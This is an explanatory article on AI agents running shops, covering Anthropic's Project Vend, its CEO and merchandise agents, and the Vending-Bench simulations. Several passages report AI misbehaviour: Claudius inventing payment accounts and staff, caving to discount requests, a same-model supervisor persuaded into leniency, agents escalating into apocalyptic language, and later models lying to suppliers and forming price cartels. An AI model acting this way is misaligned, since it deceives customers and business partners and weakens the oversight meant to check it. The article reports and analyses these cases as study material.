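# Managerial hierarchies and role-specialized agent teams in AI-run businesses

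## What is an AI-run business, and why give one a hierarchy?

In an AI-run business, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, makes the everyday decisions about what to stock, what to charge, which supplier to use and how to answer complaints. People usually still do the physical work. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by letting them run shops, described this arrangement to Fortune (2026) as having zero human "decision-makers". At the company's San Francisco store, Andon Market, an AI called Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

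Early experiments put one AI in charge of the whole business. When it did badly, some experimenters added other AIs, such as a manager or one that handled only one line of products. The idea comes from human firms, and how well it carries over to AIs is an open question. The first example here is a shop run by a single AI, which Andon Labs opened in 2025 with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

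### The parts of an AI shopkeeper

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act in repeated steps, using tools, toward a goal. A tool is a function that the model can trigger by writing a request in a fixed format, for example to search the web, send an email or change a price. Software outside the model carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read.

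Suppose a customer of a small office shop asks for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk. The model reads the message and writes a search request. The software runs the search and returns a list of suppliers. The model emails one of them to ask for a quote. When the quote arrives, the model sets a price and answers the customer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this loop in symbols. The agent chooses an action based on its history so far, a = π(h), where π is the model's way of deciding. The environment returns an observation, o = E(a). The history h then grows to include a and o, and the loop starts again.

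The growth of h becomes a problem when a shop stays open for weeks, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and a few weeks of messages, orders and search results will not fit. The scaffold determines what the model sees at each step and what it must look up in its notes. The scaffold is everything around the model: its instructions, tools and memory, and the rules for when it acts. The same model can run a shop poorly with one scaffold and passably with another.

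Engineers also distinguish agents from workflows. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines a workflow as a system whose steps a programmer has fixed in advance, and an agent as one that directs its own steps. A workflow for quoting prices would look up the cost every time because that step is written into the code. An agent might quote a price without looking up the cost.

In a business run by more than one agent, a supervising agent sets goals for other agents or approves their decisions. It is called a CEO agent if the experimenters gave it that title. A specialist agent does one part of the work, such as designing and ordering T-shirts, with its own instructions and tools. The agents form a hierarchy if a supervising agent directs or approves the others' work, and a flat team if they share messages and have no supervisor. Agents pass work to each other through handoffs, usually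 a message or a summary such as "customer wants 20 shirts by Friday, quoted $15 each". The receiving agent may have no other information about the work.

### One agent in charge: Project Vend, phase one

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs first tested an AI-run business in simulation with *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a virtual vending machine. Each sub-task is very simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. In Project Vend, the test moved to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025.

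The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Under its instructions, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of June 2025 prints in part, Claudius owned the shop, had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It chose the stock, set prices at the checkout, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to Anthropic's employees on Slack, the office messaging service. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and the people who restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

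Claudius did some of this well but had trouble with money. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when somebody asked for the chocolate milk, started a pre-order service after an employee suggested one, and turned down requests for harmful items.

The most expensive failure began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without researching them and so sold cubes below cost. TIME, which saw the research before publication, reported an order of around 40 cubes, most of which sold at a loss. Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?*, in The New Yorker, put the loss on a single April day at 17 percent of the shop's net worth.

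Discounts hurt the business more slowly. Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and then into lowering earlier quotes to match. Kevin Troy of Anthropic told TIME that appeals to fairness often worked, such as a complaint that a colleague had a code and the customer did not. Claudius also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. At one point it was offering a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, and one of them pointed out that they made up "99%" of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

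Claudius also missed easy chances to make money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

Claudius also invented facts. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist. On 31 March it referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not say what had caused this.

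Anthropic published the financial result as a chart of net value. TIME reported that the value fell from $1,000 to just under $800, while Sherry's article in Inc., *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month*, put the final value at around $770. The shop lost between a fifth and a quarter of its value in five weeks, and if Lewis-Kraus's figure is right, one bad day of tungsten sales accounts for much of the loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius."

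The programmer Simon Willison wrote that his first thought on reading about the set-up was gullibility. Anthropic similarly suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests, and it blamed the scaffold for many of the other problems. It proposed firmer instructions, better search, software for keeping track of customers and, in the longer term, training on business decisions, but it did not propose adding a second agent.

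### Reasons for adding agents

By December 2025, according to phase two of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop had a CEO agent and a specialist agent for custom merchandise. Some arguments for adding such agents are specific to the shop, while others come from Anthropic's engineering guidance for other kinds of work. These arguments address some of the failures of phase one better than others.

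Anthropic wanted the CEO agent to put Claudius under "more pressure to perform" and to curb the discounts. Claudius spent its days talking to customers who wanted low prices and had no reason to push for a profit. A supervising agent that sets a target margin and stays out of the customer chat could counter that pressure. But this helps only if the goal is right and the supervisor enforces it. An agent can meet a weekly sales target by selling below cost, and a supervisor built on the same model has the same training to be helpful, so it may also be too lenient.

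A hierarchy can also provide a second check on decisions, which is a separate benefit because a checker need not set goals. *Building effective agents* describes a pattern in which one model call produces an answer and another evaluates it, and recommends it where the criteria are clear. Whether a price is above what the business paid is one such criterion. However, the worker and its checker may tend to make or overlook the same mistakes. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that copies of one model under different role names are not automatically independent evidence, and that a critic that sees the same misleading context as the worker is not an external verifier. If Claudius asks its supervisor to approve "the agreed employee discount" when no one agreed to one, the supervisor needs some way to find that out.

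Narrower jobs can help when one agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, says that an agent with too many tools, often 20 or more, struggles to pick the right one, and that a single agent does poorly when it must switch between, for example, being patient with customers and following rules rigidly. Claudius is unlikely to have had the first problem, because it had only a handful of tools, but the second fits it fairly well. Specialization also has drawbacks. Someone has to route each request to the right specialist, a misrouted request gets a poor result, and each specialist adds another set of instructions to maintain.

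Another reason is to keep irrelevant information out of an agent's context window. In Anthropic's example, a customer-support agent looks up an order and receives more than 2,000 tokens of order history (a token is a word or a piece of one), most of it irrelevant to the complaint. If a second agent reads the history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter, the first can stay focused on its task. This works only if the summary includes what the first agent needs. If a purchasing agent reports "40 cubes in stock" but leaves out what they cost, the selling agent could sell them at a loss, as Claudius did. Kim and colleagues treat this as a built-in "coordination tax", because a team must compress what it knows into messages, while a single agent has its whole history in one stream. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends a partial remedy, in which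 agents save their work in a shared store and pass along a reference to it instead of retelling it.

Parallel work has the most impressive result of any argument for using a team of agents, but it suits a small shop least. Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that sends out several others to search at the same time, and it beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, which splits into separate searches. Shopkeeping mostly does not split that way, because the price depends on the cost, the cost on the supplier, and the supplier on what the customer wants. Anthropic warns against using teams for work with many dependencies. Parallel agents also duplicate each other's work when their instructions are vague. In one early run, one agent researched the 2021 shortage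 of car chips while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

All of these additions cost money. Anthropic found that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It has also seen developers spend months building an elaborate team and then find that better instructions for one agent worked equally well.

### Profit, reliability and a fair test

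Profit is the obvious measure of a shop's performance. For a team of agents, the calculation should subtract the cost of running the models, which rises with each agent. Profit is also the usual measure in simulated businesses. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run vending operations, places itself among tests that judge mainly by the accumulated economic outcome, because a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them. However, it is hard to tell from a final balance why a business did well or badly, and a single lucky sale can hide poor decisions.

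So a second outcome to judge is reliability, meaning how consistently the business does ordinary things correctly from week to week and from run to run. A reliable shop quotes prices above cost, tells customers the truth, keeps its delivery promises and refuses bad deals. Reliability doesn't always match financial results. Claudius's promise to turn up in a blazer was a serious lapse in reliability that may not have lost the business any money, and a shop with honest records and sound prices can still lose money if nobody wants its stock.

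An experimenter can credit a change in either outcome to the organization only if nothing else changed. Kim and colleagues compared one single-agent arrangement with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping the task instructions, tools and computing budget identical. They say that earlier comparisons let all three vary, so the effect of the team couldn't be separated from that of a better prompt or a bigger budget. In their tests, the effect of using a team ranged from an 80.8 percent improvement on a financial-analysis task to a 70 percent loss on a planning task. This kind of test, which adds or removes one part of a system and holds the rest fixed, is called an ablation.

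Equal token use is the condition that experimenters most easily overlook. Anthropic says that its research teams work mainly because they help "spend enough tokens to solve the problem", and on one public test of web searching, token use alone accounted for 80 percent of the variation in performance. That makes it hard to attribute the 90.2 percent to teamwork. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did better when both sides had the same allowance of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. If a supervising agent doubles a shop's token bill, the fair comparison is with a single agent given the same doubled allowance, perhaps one that has to reread each quote before sending it.

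A fair test also needs repeated runs. Agents take different paths even from identical instructions, as Anthropic found with its research system, and a real shop adds unpredictable customers. Much of Claudius's loss goes back to one employee's joke about tungsten. Without that joke, the same agent with the same scaffold might have finished the month with about as much money as it started with, and would have been judged less harshly. Simulations can run the same year many times, but a trial in a real shop can't be repeated under the same conditions.

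The real shops did not meet this standard, and their operators did not intend them to. Anthropic called Project Vend a "free-form experiment". Between the first and second phases, it changed the model, the instructions and the tools as well as adding agents. It also kept changing the set-up throughout, with no clear boundary between the phases, so any change in the shop's profits after the CEO agent arrived could have had other causes.

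## What did the CEO agent change in Anthropic's office shop?

Anthropic added a CEO agent, which it named Seymour Cash, to stop the discounts and giveaways that had cost Claudius money in phase one. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, says a member of his team got $200 out of Claudius by saying it had already promised a discount. Tricks like this were common early on. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, in June 2026 that Claudius wasn't putting the finances first. So the experimenters made Seymour Cash to monitor Claudius, with instructions to always put profit first.

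### The chain of command

Claudius kept its job of dealing with customers and suppliers. Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business* transcribes a video in which Anthropic's staff explain that Cash, the CEO agent, was more responsible for "the long-running health of the business". The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's diagram of the new arrangement, which has Cash at the top, linked by Slack channels to Claudius, a specialist merchandise agent and the human staff.

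Cash set goals with a tool for "objectives and key results", a management method that pairs each aim with a number to measure progress. Anthropic's two examples are selling 100 items that week and making no sales at a loss. The second goal prevents Claudius from meeting the first by selling below cost. Claudius had to report back in the agents' own Slack channel, where the two also discussed strategy.

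In one message that Anthropic published, Cash congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, which it said was 208 percent of the target. In the same message, which ended with "Build the empire," Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter, of which the shop had so far earned $2,649.20. It also required Claudius to get the CEO's approval for all financial decisions and to price everything at a margin of at least 50 percent, so an item that cost the shop $10 had to sell for at least $20.

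The target looks out of reach. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the total sales of all seven of the company's vending machines, in the offices of several companies, at just over $14,000 by late August. Cash, whose job was to watch the money, also made a small subtraction error in the same message. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but $15,000 minus $2,649.20 is $12,350.80.

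When a customer wanted a special price, Claudius and Cash negotiated until they agreed on an offer, Graham told CBS News. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself and had to go through a human, which added another check on purchases. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar barrier enforcing the rule on CEO approval. Claudius received that rule as a line in a message, so it worked only if Claudius remembered it and asked for approval.

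Claudius probably did ask most of the time. In its August report, Andon Labs describes a deployment for an unnamed customer in which a CEO agent had supervised two operations agents for months. Andon Labs saw no case of an operations agent trying to overrule or get around a CEO decision. The description fits Anthropic's shop, whose CEO also talked about its "empire". The margin rule seems to have held less well. The Decoder reads Anthropic's chart of the top products as showing a 50 percent loss on hats with the shop's own brand name. Anthropic isn't sure why the hats sold so cheaply, and some may have sold before Cash wrote the rule.

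### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half, according to Anthropic. Cash also turned down more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently. But it approved such requests about eight times as often as it denied them, which implies more than 800 approvals. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

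A denial rate of one in nine doesn't easily explain an 80 percent fall in discounts. If Cash had treated every kind of request alike, its refusals would have stopped only about a ninth of the discounts Claudius asked for. Cash may have been strict about discounts and approved nearly everything else, or Claudius may have requested fewer discounts because it now needed permission. The fall may also have had little to do with Cash, since Anthropic says that better instructions helped Claudius resist unwise discounts and that Anthropic's employees got tired of pressing for deals. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

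Axel Backlund, Petersson's co-founder, told Latent Space that Cash was very strict at first and kept track of the margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough back and forth, the two agents ended up with the same view. Cash was supposed to be a counterweight to customers who wanted low prices, but only Claudius heard from the customers, and it passed on arguments that had already convinced it.

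A refund can cost a shop much more than the discount it replaces. In a hypothetical example, an item costs the shop $10 and sells for $20, which just meets Cash's margin rule.

| What the shop does (invented figures) | Customer pays | Goods cost the shop | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at full price | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| Gives a 25 percent discount | $15 | $10 | $5 |
| Refunds the full price, and the customer keeps the item | $0 | $10 | −$10 |
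| Gives a $20 store credit, which the customer spends on a second item | $20 | $20 | $0 |

Compared with a sale at full price, giving an unhappy customer a 25 percent discount costs the shop $5, while a refund costs it $20, four times as much.

Whether the shop gained overall depends on how many refunds it gave before Cash arrived, which Anthropic didn't publish. Suppose the invented shop used to give 100 of these discounts and 10 of these refunds in a quarter, at a cost of $500 and $200, or $700 in total. If discounts fall by 80 percent and refunds triple, the 20 remaining discounts cost $100 and the 30 refunds cost $600, so the total is still $700. If the shop had started with only 5 refunds, its total would fall from $600 to $400, and if it had started with 20, its total would rise from $900 to $1,300. With these two changes alone, the shop comes out ahead only if it used to lose more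 than two and a half times as much on discounts as on refunds. The halving of giveaways would improve the result, and the doubling of store credits would make it worse.

Cash's rules may help explain the shift. The 50 percent margin rule applies to prices, and a 25 percent discount on the item in the example breaks it, because $5 of profit on a $15 price is a margin of only 33 percent. A refund leaves the price unchanged, and because it comes after the sale, an agent that counts sales made at a loss could also miss it. An agent could therefore please a customer and still respect a minimum price by charging the full price and then refunding the money. Nobody has shown that Claudius or Cash reasoned this way, but the numbers changed as one would expect if they had.

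The refunds may also have innocent explanations. Anthropic opened new locations during phase two, and a shop that sells more will have more refunds. Anthropic also gave Claudius a tool for collecting payment before placing an order, and customers who prepay for something that never arrives should get their money back. Such a refund may lose the shop only the profit it would have made, or nothing if it could never have obtained the item. Anthropic says that the refunds and credits "led to entirely forgone revenue", but doesn't say what they were for.

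### Conversations at night

Claudius and Cash also used the Slack channel for reports to chat when they had nothing to report, and the people running the shop sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had been talking all night. In one exchange that Anthropic published, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had gone from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Anthropic's shops, in San Francisco, New York and London, were on only two continents. Claudius called the result the absolute pinnacle of achievement and replied with a list of figures, including 27 notes about the journey.

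When Andon Labs grouped the agents' messages by meaning, one group was labeled something like religious, existential and transcendent. Anthropic compares the conversations to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it described when it released the Claude 4 models. A Latent Space host recalled that in those earlier tests, two copies of Claude left to talk to each other drifted into emojis and remarks about silence being golden.

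Petersson hypothesizes that the models remain helpful assistants "deep down", regardless of their instructions. Customer messages keep arriving during the day, but when the agents talk only to each other for hours, their context windows fill up with each other's messages, and he thinks they then converge on the behavior their training gave them. If he is right, the hierarchy helped cause the problem, because it gave Claudius a colleague to talk to at night that ran on the same model and shared its enthusiasm.

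In the August report, the language of Cash's counterpart could also escalate without Claudius. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs processed by hand, and its staff didn't respond for a while. After a little over 30 minutes, by the agent's own count, the CEO was writing in its reasoning about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the annihilation of the empire. It also created many notes and tasks that Andon Labs calls practically meaningless. The company has seen such language grow over time as models interact with themselves and each other. In extreme cases, agents treat the situation as so urgent that they stop using their tools efficiently.

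Nobody has published what the night-time conversations cost. Backlund complained that the agents were "just like burning tokens", and Anthropic doesn't mention the cost of running the models in its account of the shop's profits. Anthropic eventually curbed the rambling with "more aggressive prompting", meaning firmer instructions. It doesn't give the new wording, and it says the change solved only some of the CEO's problems.

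### Did the CEO help the shop make money?

Anthropic writes that the business may have started to make money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it", and that pressure from above wasn't much help and might even have been a hindrance. It allows that a more disciplined leader could have made phase two more profitable. Its explanation is that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and so shared many of its blind spots. In the video that Learning Library transcribes, a member of staff says that having Claude as both CEO and store manager was "just too similar".

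The published evidence can't confirm or refute that verdict. Anthropic published no run of the phase-two shop without Cash, and it changed much else over the same months, including the model and tools. A better model might have given fewer discounts even without a boss. The figures on discounts, refunds and denials only count what the agents did. Estimating the effect on profit would require the dollar value of each concession and some way to know what Claudius would have done alone with the same newer model and tools.

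The timing gives weak support to Anthropic's doubts. Cash was already setting targets in the third quarter. In late August, Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help. The Decoder, describing Anthropic's chart of weekly results, dates the steady profits from October. If the CEO had been the main cause of the recovery, results would probably have improved sooner, although its effect could have been slow or appeared only once Anthropic had fixed its instructions. Learning Library's own summary of the transcript credits the supervising agent and the new hierarchy with turning a failing experiment into a modestly profitable one. The speakers in the video are more careful. They say that the business stabilized after the new agents arrived and the underlying architecture changed, and they don't separate the two.

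Cash may have helped the shop by refusing at least 100 concessions that Claudius wanted to make. Claudius alone would probably have made many of them. If each was worth $5, which is an invented figure, the refusals saved the shop at least $500. That is a noticeable amount for a business that had taken in $2,649.20 at one point in the quarter. The benefit would be smaller if the 800 or more requests that Cash approved included refunds that Claudius would not have given by itself.

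The approval rule could also have reduced discounts without Cash refusing any. An employee who has to ask the boss for every discount may ask for fewer, and can tell customers that the decision is out of their hands. Claudius once used the rule in roughly this way. When a member of staff pointed out that it had no authority to hire a security guard, it backed off and added that this would need CEO approval anyway. If the rule discouraged many discounts, the low denial rate would understate the CEO's influence, because it leaves out the requests Claudius never made.

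Andon Labs has some evidence that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking it to consider whether its plans are feasible, helps counteract customers who are trying to exploit it. But in the cases Andon Labs describes, the reminders came from the company's employees or from well-meaning customers, who could see that a plan was absurd. Cash had the goal in its instructions but could still be persuaded to act against it.

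Anthropic could have tested the CEO's effect more directly. It had shops in three cities, so it could have left one without a CEO, or switched the approval rule on and off in alternate weeks while changing nothing else. Either test would have been rough, because customers differ between offices and talk to each other, but the CEO would have been the main difference in the comparison.

By June 2026 the shop was running on a newer Sonnet model, and Backlund said the two agents had divided the work well. Cash handled new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, while Claudius dealt with daily requests. Claudius had also become less likely to quote prices that were too low, so it had less need for a strict boss. Cash's new role was closer to that of a second specialist than a supervisor, which may suit the pair better than the original design did.

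The new arrangement had coordination problems. Both agents could now buy things from Amazon, and Cash once told Claudius to leave a purchase to it. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the order had gone through. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. Petersson half expected Cash to fire Claudius. When a host asked for rules of thumb about when to use a CEO agent, Backlund said that Andon Labs had "almost explored this too little" and had only an intuition that the arrangement didn't work with the earlier models.

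## Which other changes could explain the shop's recovery?

Adding Seymour Cash was one of many changes that Anthropic made to the shop in 2025. The company also replaced the model twice, gave Claudius better tools and a rule for checking prices, added an agent for custom merchandise and opened machines in other cities. Meanwhile, its employees grew tired of asking for deals. Any of these could have raised profits, and many overlapped because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up without clearly separating the phases.

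The Decoder dates the shop's steady profits from October. By late August, some of the agents run by Andon Labs were already using Sonnet 4, the successor to phase one's Sonnet 3.7, without making a meaningful profit, so the first upgrade wasn't enough by itself, at least not quickly. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September and later put it in charge of the shop. Anthropic doesn't say when it made the switch, but if it did so soon after the release, the new model arrived just as the steady profits began.

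### Checking before quoting

Anthropic thinks Claudius probably struggled in phase one because it lacked the right tools. It gave Claudius an inventory system that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. Claudius could already search the web, but a new browser let it open suppliers' pages to read prices and delivery details, and it could now do deeper research to compare suppliers. Anthropic also gave it a tool for setting itself reminders, which might have helped with the $100 offer for Irn-Bru it had missed.

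Another addition was customer relationship management software, which sales departments use to keep track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Claudius had needed something like it in phase one, when, according to Lewis-Kraus, several customers complained about orders that never came and poor inventory management got in the way of the tungsten orders. An agent whose context window holds only recent messages can look up an old order in such software, provided that it recorded the order correctly and checks the software.

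A tool for creating payment links let Claudius collect the money before ordering an item. This protected the shop from customers who didn't pay, or who changed their minds after it had ordered something like a tungsten cube. It didn't prevent losses from bad pricing, since customers could also pay in advance for items that Claudius had priced below cost.

Anthropic dealt with bad prices mainly by giving Claudius a procedure. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery time, so Anthropic instructed it to check both with its research tools before answering. To use invented figures, if Claudius guessed $40 for a metal cube and the cheapest supplier charged $60, the shop would lose $20 on the sale. If it checked first, it might quote $90, and the employee could either buy the cube at a profit to the shop or decide against it. Anthropic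 says that prices tended to go up and waits got longer, and it counts the procedure among its most effective changes. It writes that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters" and compares procedures to a kind of institutional memory.

An incident in Andon Labs' August report helps explain why having cost information might not be enough. An agent running on Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including special orders, and told one customer that the offer covered a Tesla Cybertruck. When somebody asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345 against revenue of $40. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders. The agent could estimate its costs but didn't do so until somebody asked, whereas a procedure prompts that check before every quote.

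Anthropic writes of "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it used instructions rather than a fixed workflow, so Claudius could still skip the check. Better models usually follow instructions more reliably, so the procedure may have worked partly because Anthropic had upgraded the model. The Decoder claimed in a heading of its article on phase two that structure drives profitability more than raw intelligence. Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish this, because the company never reported a trial of the old model with the new procedure, or of the new model without it.

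### Clothius, the merchandise agent

Anthropic's employees wanted T-shirts, hats, socks and other custom goods, so the company added a second specialist agent, Clothius. Clothius had its own tools for designing items to a customer's specifications. For example, it could put a particular image on an object and then order it.

Clothius made mostly clothing, but its most popular product was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. Based on Anthropic's chart of the top 15 products, The Decoder reports that the stress ball had a profit margin of more than 40 percent, so the shop kept over $4 of every $10 in sales after paying for the goods. If the exact margin was under 50 percent, the stress ball fell below Cash's minimum but still made money. Anthropic says that many of Clothius's products earned a decent profit, but names the shop-branded hats as an exception, with a 50 percent loss. If the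 chart's margins are profit divided by price, a hat that cost the shop $15 sold for $10.

Clothius made money on some kinds of tungsten cube, the product that had done the most damage in phase one. This became much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and no longer had to pay an outside engraver to put logos on the cubes. Claudius could have used the same machine. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop paid anything toward it. If Andon Labs bore the whole cost, the cubes looked more profitable than they would have in an independent business.

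Anthropic thinks Clothius did better than Cash partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. This is plausible, since an employee can order a T-shirt from Clothius and chips from Claudius without either agent needing to know much about the other's customers. Cash had to rule on Claudius's dealings with customers, so their jobs overlapped. Clothius also didn't have to catch anyone else's mistakes, so it mattered less if it shared Claudius's weaknesses.

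Clothius brought new tools and products, which could have raised profits without a second agent. Branded goods may have been easy to sell. Lewis-Kraus reports that Anthropic has a near-total ban on branded merchandise, so an employee who wanted an Anthropic stress ball probably had few other places to get one. The Coke Zero in the fridge, by contrast, competed with free Coke Zero nearby. Anthropic could have distinguished the effect of the new tools and products from that of the second agent by giving Claudius the design tools for a month and letting it sell the same goods alone. If separating the roles helped Claudius focus, profits on food and drinks should have risen after Clothius arrived, but Anthropic doesn't give that comparison.

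Clothius, the specialist, may have started work well before the recovery. If the two operations agents in Andon Labs' August report were Claudius and Clothius, they had already worked together for months, and adding Clothius had not led to a meaningful profit by the end of the summer.

### New locations and tired customers

During phase two the business grew from one machine to four, adding a second in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. According to Anthropic, employees outside San Francisco had felt left out, and the shop couldn't yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items when it expanded abroad.

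More machines could bring in more sales and profit even if Claudius ran the original shop no better than before. Anthropic's profit chart combines all the locations. If the first machine loses $50 in a week and three new ones make $30 each (invented figures), the chart shows a profit of $40. The new customers may also have behaved differently from the employees in San Francisco, who had spent months learning how to get things out of Claudius.

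Anthropic noticed that its staff were trying to trick Claudius less often as some lost interest. It says this helped with discounts, but adds that many employees had just moved on to other tricks. The effect on profit could be large. If Claudius gives in to one request in five, and employees go from 100 requests a month to 40, discounts fall from 20 to 8 with no change in the agent. Better prompts and Cash's refusals would also have reduced the number of discounts.

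Human help may also have affected the shop's recovery. Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened in the businesses over the summer, and in December Anthropic wrote that its agents still needed a great deal of human support, including rescue from awkward situations with customers. Nobody has published how many hours this took or whether the hours rose or fell. Even a small change could matter, because cancelling one absurd order may raise a week's profit more than any of the software does.

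### How much a newer model can change

Anthropic didn't train any of its models specifically to run a shop, so each upgrade replaced one general-purpose model with another. Andon Labs' simulated shop, Vending-Bench, is better than the real one for measuring the effect of changing only the model, because each model gets the same instructions and tools.

In the original version, from February 2025, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks for wholesalers online and orders by email, and another language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula decides how many items customers buy. Each product has a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to changes from the reference price. For example, a drink might cost the shop $1 and normally sell 10 a day at $2, with an elasticity of −1.5.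 Raising the price by 20 percent, to $2.40, cuts sales by 30 percent, to 7, and lowers the daily profit from $10 to $9.80. Cutting the price to $1.60 raises sales to 13 but lowers the profit to $7.80. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weather, the day of the week, the season and the variety of products, and adds some random variation.

An agent's score is its net worth at the end, which is the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. *Vending-Bench* gives the average of five runs for each model:

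| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| Human, one attempt | $844.05 | $844.05 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | $582.33 | $420.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 |

Sonnet ended with about six times as much as Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, and Haiku finished with less than it started with. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human but charged too little for them, a mistake Claudius also made.

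Even the best model, Sonnet, was unreliable. One of its five runs ended without a sale, and only three increased its net worth. Net worth also includes unsold stock, so it can make an agent that fills its storeroom look more successful than it is. Of all the runs by the two best models, only one ended with more cash than the initial $500.

Many of the failures began with the same small error. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent acted as if the goods had arrived. It told a helper agent, which acted as the machine's restocker, to load them, and got an error because they weren't due until later that day. A human could have waited or checked the inventory again, but the agents often turned to unrelated actions and didn't recover. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated the business as closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.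 A rule to check the inventory before restocking, similar to Anthropic's rule for quoting prices, would probably have prevented much of this.

Backlund and Petersson also changed the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. They gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of its own history to read, and it did worse with more. Removing the daily fee didn't raise its sales either, because the agent then seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. These were small tests with a weak model, but they suggest that more information doesn't always help an agent, and that some financial pressure might.

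The second version of the simulation adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Each run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the money in the account at the end, so unsold stock no longer counts. The agent's instructions also mention a cost of $100 per million tokens it writes, according to the web summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. This makes the score a little closer to profit after the cost of running the model. Because the rules changed so much, scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

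TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported that Claude Opus 5 topped the new leaderboard in July 2026 with an average balance of $11,181.87 over five runs. That is about 22 times its starting money, but less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents the same average as if Opus 5 had earned it in the Arena, a separate contest in which several agents compete on one street. In the Arena round that TechFeed describes, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

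Newer models haven't always done better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) called that model "much worse" on Vending-Bench than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 was also more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that earlier models had used deception to win and that Opus 4.8 formed price cartels less often. But dishonesty doesn't guarantee a high score. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says that the next model, Claude Fable 5, went back to lying to suppliers about rival quotes, yet Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that tracks news of the company, says that it underperformed.

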